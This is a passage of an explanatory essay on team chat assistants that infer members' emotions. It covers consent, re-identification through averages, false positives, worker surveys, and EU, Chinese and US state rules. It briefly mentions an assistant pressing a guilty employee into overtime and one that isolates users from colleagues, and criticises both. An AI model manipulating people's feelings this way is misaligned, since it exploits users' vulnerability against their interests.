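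Finally, the developer should check whether the assistant is reducing people's contact with one another. Even a single message can be a warning sign if the assistant sides against a colleague or presents itself as the only one who understands. Over several months, the developer can compare how often members turn to one another for support in teams with and without the assistant. If Ana used to talk to a colleague about her problems five times a week and now does so twice, the developer has reason to investigate, even if she rates the assistant highly. The assistant can't observe lunches or phone calls, so the developer would have to ask members about them.

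## Consent, privacy and the law

A developer should ask group members whether the assistant may infer their feelings, long before asking how it has affected them. Often one person makes that decision for the whole group. A manager adds the assistant to the team's chat, or a father sets it up for his family, and it can then analyze everyone who writes there.

Facebook could at least argue that each user had accepted its data policy. Dana may not have accepted anything, because the assistant was already in the chat when she joined. The assistant also learns about members from what others write. If Ana posts that Chidi sounded almost cheerful on the phone, she gives the assistant evidence about him, whatever he has agreed to. To protect him, a privacy setting would have to stop the assistant from drawing conclusions about him from anyone's messages, not just his own.

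The strictest rule is that the assistant infers nobody's feelings until everyone has agreed. If each person agrees with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all four members of the team will agree about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴), and all members of a group of ten about 35 percent of the time. A looser rule would allow inferences about only those who agree. But if Chidi refuses, his colleagues may notice that the assistant never responds to his mood and wonder why he refused. Under the strict rule, the developer can collect the answers privately and leave the feature off if anyone says no, so the team would know that someone had refused but not who.

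Agreement also means little from someone who can't safely refuse. Dana is new, and her manager is asking. Hungary's data protection authority considered this kind of imbalance in a 2022 case about Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyze emotions in the voices of customers and employees. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the authority said the employees' interests needed separate consideration because their subordinate position made them vulnerable. It ordered the bank to stop analyzing emotions.

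### Who sees an inferred feeling, and for how long

The assistant needs its guess about Chidi to choose a reply, but nobody else needs to read that guess. If anyone sees it, it should be Chidi, who can correct it.

Averaging gives people little privacy in a small team. Suppose a manager sees only the team's average mood, on a scale from 1 to 10. It is 5 on Monday, when all four members are there, and 6 on Tuesday, when Chidi is away. If the others' moods haven't changed, the manager can work out that Chidi's score on Monday was 4 × 5 − 3 × 6 = 2.

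A correct inference can harm Chidi if the manager learns that he is relieved, suspects he wants to leave and gives his best project to someone else. A wrong inference can cause the same harm to someone who never thought of leaving. Suppose 5 of 100 employees plan to leave, and a system flags 80 percent of them and 10 percent of everyone else. It will flag 4 people who plan to leave and 9 or 10 who don't, so about 70 percent of its flags will be wrong. The people it wrongly flags can't easily defend themselves, because they may never find out why their manager has become colder towards them.

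The assistant has little reason to keep these guesses for long. A note about Ana's anger on the afternoon of the refusal will hardly help it a month later, but could embarrass her in a performance review. The assistant could delete its guesses after each exchange and keep only the corrections that members ask it to remember. Testing requires keeping the guesses longer, but the developer can store them where the manager has no access and delete them after scoring. Removing the names isn't enough to make them anonymous, because anyone on the team would recognize the person who led the bid.

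### How workers regard emotion inference

For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers aged 25 to 64, who regarded emotion inference as a deep violation of their privacy. The researchers also concluded that emotion inference could enforce emotional labor, which means managing the feelings one shows as part of a job. Such pressure would also make the assistant's evidence less reliable, because if Dana knows that the assistant reports low moods, she has another reason to type "I'm fine".

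The University of Michigan's *Emotion AI Will Not Fix the Workplace* describes a survey that gave 395 American adults hypothetical scenarios. One third saw no benefit to themselves as employees. Those who did see benefits had serious concerns, including loss of privacy and more power for employers. Workers also said emotional surveillance would make them anxious and distract them, because they would be trying to get favorable readings from the system. In the University of Michigan's *Emotion-tracking AI on the job*, a participant with a diagnosed mental health condition feared that an employer might use inferences about their emotions to fire them or deny them a raise.

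Consent and confidentiality don't remove these objections. In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, a manuscript under review, Roemmich and Andalibi asked two groups of American adults to judge 56 scenarios. One was a nationally representative group of 300, and the other was a group of 385 made up of people of color, people of minority genders and people with mental illness. The scenarios covered 14 purposes and two kinds of data, images or video and speech or text. Participants generally judged them unfavorably, even though in every scenario people had consented and the information would stay confidential.

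Purpose made a considerable difference. At work, participants judged inference more favorably when it served safety, mental health support for whole groups or better mental health resources, and less favorably when it served medical diagnosis. The minority group had stronger privacy concerns but was also more positive about uses that could improve support and access to care. So an employer can't treat a single permission to "analyze emotions" as consent to every use. The study provides less evidence about whether people would prefer an assistant that only reads text, because it combined speech and text in one category, and the manuscript contradicts itself about whether participants disliked that category or facial analysis more.

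Researchers are building such systems for offices anyway. *The workplace learns to feel*, an IBM article by Brodsky, describes work by Aniket Bera's laboratory at Purdue University on an assistant that joins meetings and tracks signals such as slumped posture and drifting eye contact. If it infers that people have lost interest, it might suggest slowing down. Bera also describes a tool that could detect emotional exhaustion across teams and alert a manager. At Stanford, Nick Haber's laboratory is putting agents into workplace Slack conversations to point out when the group has ignored someone's message or a participant may have withdrawn.

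Haber's agents are the most like the team's assistant, and they could easily mistake Chidi's silence for withdrawal. Bera himself warns about misread signals, especially from people of different cultures and neurodivergent people. These are mostly research projects, but companies sell similar features. *EU AI Act Shock*, from the trade publication UC Today, reports that vendors still offer workplace emotion recognition despite the European ban.

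### The European ban on inferring emotions at work

The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* quotes the Act's reasons, including the systems' limited reliability and the weak position of workers and students. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines interpret the workplace as any physical or virtual space where people work, which includes a team's chat or video call. They also apply the prohibition to hiring.

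The exceptions for therapy and safety are narrow. Therapeutic uses qualify only if the product is a certified medical device, which rules out general monitoring for stress or burnout. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so an employer can't use it to prevent fraud or protect property. Bera's burnout alert would probably be illegal in a European office if it relied on posture or voice.

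The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics, such as their face. The ban itself doesn't mention biometric data, but under the guidelines it has the same limit, so inferring emotions from written text falls outside it, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. The ban therefore doesn't cover an assistant that reads only the words in the team's chat.

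HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the guidelines count inferences from keystrokes as biometric. If the assistant measured how hard or fast Ana typed, it would no longer legally count as a text-only system.

The law is less clear about Chidi's plan to leave. The definition of emotion recognition covers intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum distinguishes the two, and gives the example of inferring an employee's intention to resign from facial expressions in meetings. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers both. If it doesn't, an employer might be allowed to infer from a video call that Chidi wants to resign, but not that he is relieved.

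The Act's distinction between text and biometric data can also be criticized, because its concerns about reliability apply to text as well, and a manager who reads that Chidi is disloyal can harm him whether the inference came from his voice or his messages. But people have more control over their words than over their faces, and a ban that included text could prohibit any workplace chatbot that recognized from a message that someone was upset and answered kindly. Restricting what employers may do with an inference would avoid that problem better than banning the inference.

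The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) says that the guidelines are non-binding and that the Court of Justice of the European Union gives the authoritative interpretation. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and became enforceable that August. A year after it took effect, no authority had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so developers had no decisions to learn from.

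### Manipulation, disclosure and the 2026 changes

The Act also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban is much narrower than most philosophers' accounts of manipulation. The assistant that asked Ben to work overtime while he felt guilty treated him badly, but one weekend of work is probably not significant harm.

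Another ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities that come from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. Guilt isn't one of the listed sources of vulnerability, but a family assistant that exploited a teenager's inexperience would be closer to what the ban covers. The Independent's list of prohibited practices includes manipulative designs that push users into substantial financial commitments.

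The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency of AI-generated content* explains two further duties that have applied since August 2, 2026. Providers must design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with AI, and organizations using emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it. The second duty also covers only emotion recognition based on biometric data, so the team must be told that the assistant is an AI system, but this part of the Act doesn't require anyone to tell them that it infers their feelings from text. Data protection law still applies, because messages and conclusions about named people are personal data.

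Emotion recognition outside work and education is legal but high-risk, which brings further duties. The European Parliament and Council postponed these duties in a 2026 amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the postponement covers stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment. Their duties now begin on December 2, 2027.

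The amendment left the ban on workplace emotion inference in place. It gave some providers more time to mark AI-generated content, but *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's regulator AKOS, notes that this extension doesn't apply to the other transparency duties. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* describes two new prohibitions that apply from December 2, 2026. They concern non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material, so they don't affect the team's assistant.

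### China and the American states

China's rules on emotional interaction services depend on the relationship a service offers, not on the data it reads. Five government agencies issued the rules in April 2026, effective July 15. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that they exclude services without such interaction, like automated customer service.

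Providers must carry out safety assessments, take measures against addiction and give extra protection to minors and elderly people. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, Article 13 requires providers to identify risks to users promptly and respond, and Article 19 requires them to offer a convenient way to leave. An exit button might satisfy Article 19 even if the AI companion pleaded with the user not to press it, though the measures against addiction might restrict such pleading.

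American state laws on companion chatbots also focus on relationships. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) says the law requires operators to disclose that the chatbot isn't human, have a procedure for mental health crises, and protect minors, for example by prompting them to take breaks. Oregon and Washington passed similar laws, which take effect on January 1, 2027. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) says both cover systems that simulate a sustained, human-like relationship, including a platonic one.

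*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) notes that the newer laws also address designs that keep people talking. Washington restricts manipulative engagement with minors. IAPP's *A view from DC* gives the examples of building romantic bonds and presenting purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship. An adult whose companion chatbot pleads with her to stay would need to rely on other rules.

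### Three versions of the team's assistant

The table applies these rules to an assistant for the team. The European column assumes that the team works in the EU.

| Version | European Union | China | State companion laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Outside the emotion ban, according to the guidelines; members must know it is AI | Probably outside, unless it offers continuing emotional interaction to the public | Probably outside, unless it simulates a relationship |
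| With voice analysis | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Same as text only | Same as text only |
| With a report to the manager | Banned if based on voice; if based on text, probably high-risk from December 2027 | The report doesn't in itself bring it within the rules | The report doesn't in itself bring it within the laws |

The text-only version could fall into the Chinese and American categories even if its software doesn't change. If Ana starts talking to it every evening as she would to a friend, it may have become a companion. Orrick warns that companies that license chatbots for their employees may have limited knowledge of what the product can do, so the manager might not notice this.

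The assistant may use voice analysis to note that Ana has raised her voice, because the Act allows a system to detect an obvious expression. It may not use it to conclude that she is angry, even if everyone consents. The guidelines tolerate some training uses. According to the law firm Wiggin, a call center may track employees' emotions only for training, and only if it doesn't share the results with the people responsible for personnel decisions. A family's assistant could legally analyze voices for emotion because a home isn't a workplace, but whoever was responsible for it under the Act might have to inform everyone it listened to that it was doing this.

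Workers may fear a text-based report to the manager more than any other version, but the emotion ban doesn't prohibit it under the Commission's interpretation. The Act's high-risk list includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behavior, so the report would probably face stricter duties from December 2027. Until then, European workers would have to rely mainly on data protection and employment law. The developer could leave the report out. If the manager wants to know whether the team needs a week before the next application, the assistant can ask each member and pass on only the answers they agree to share.
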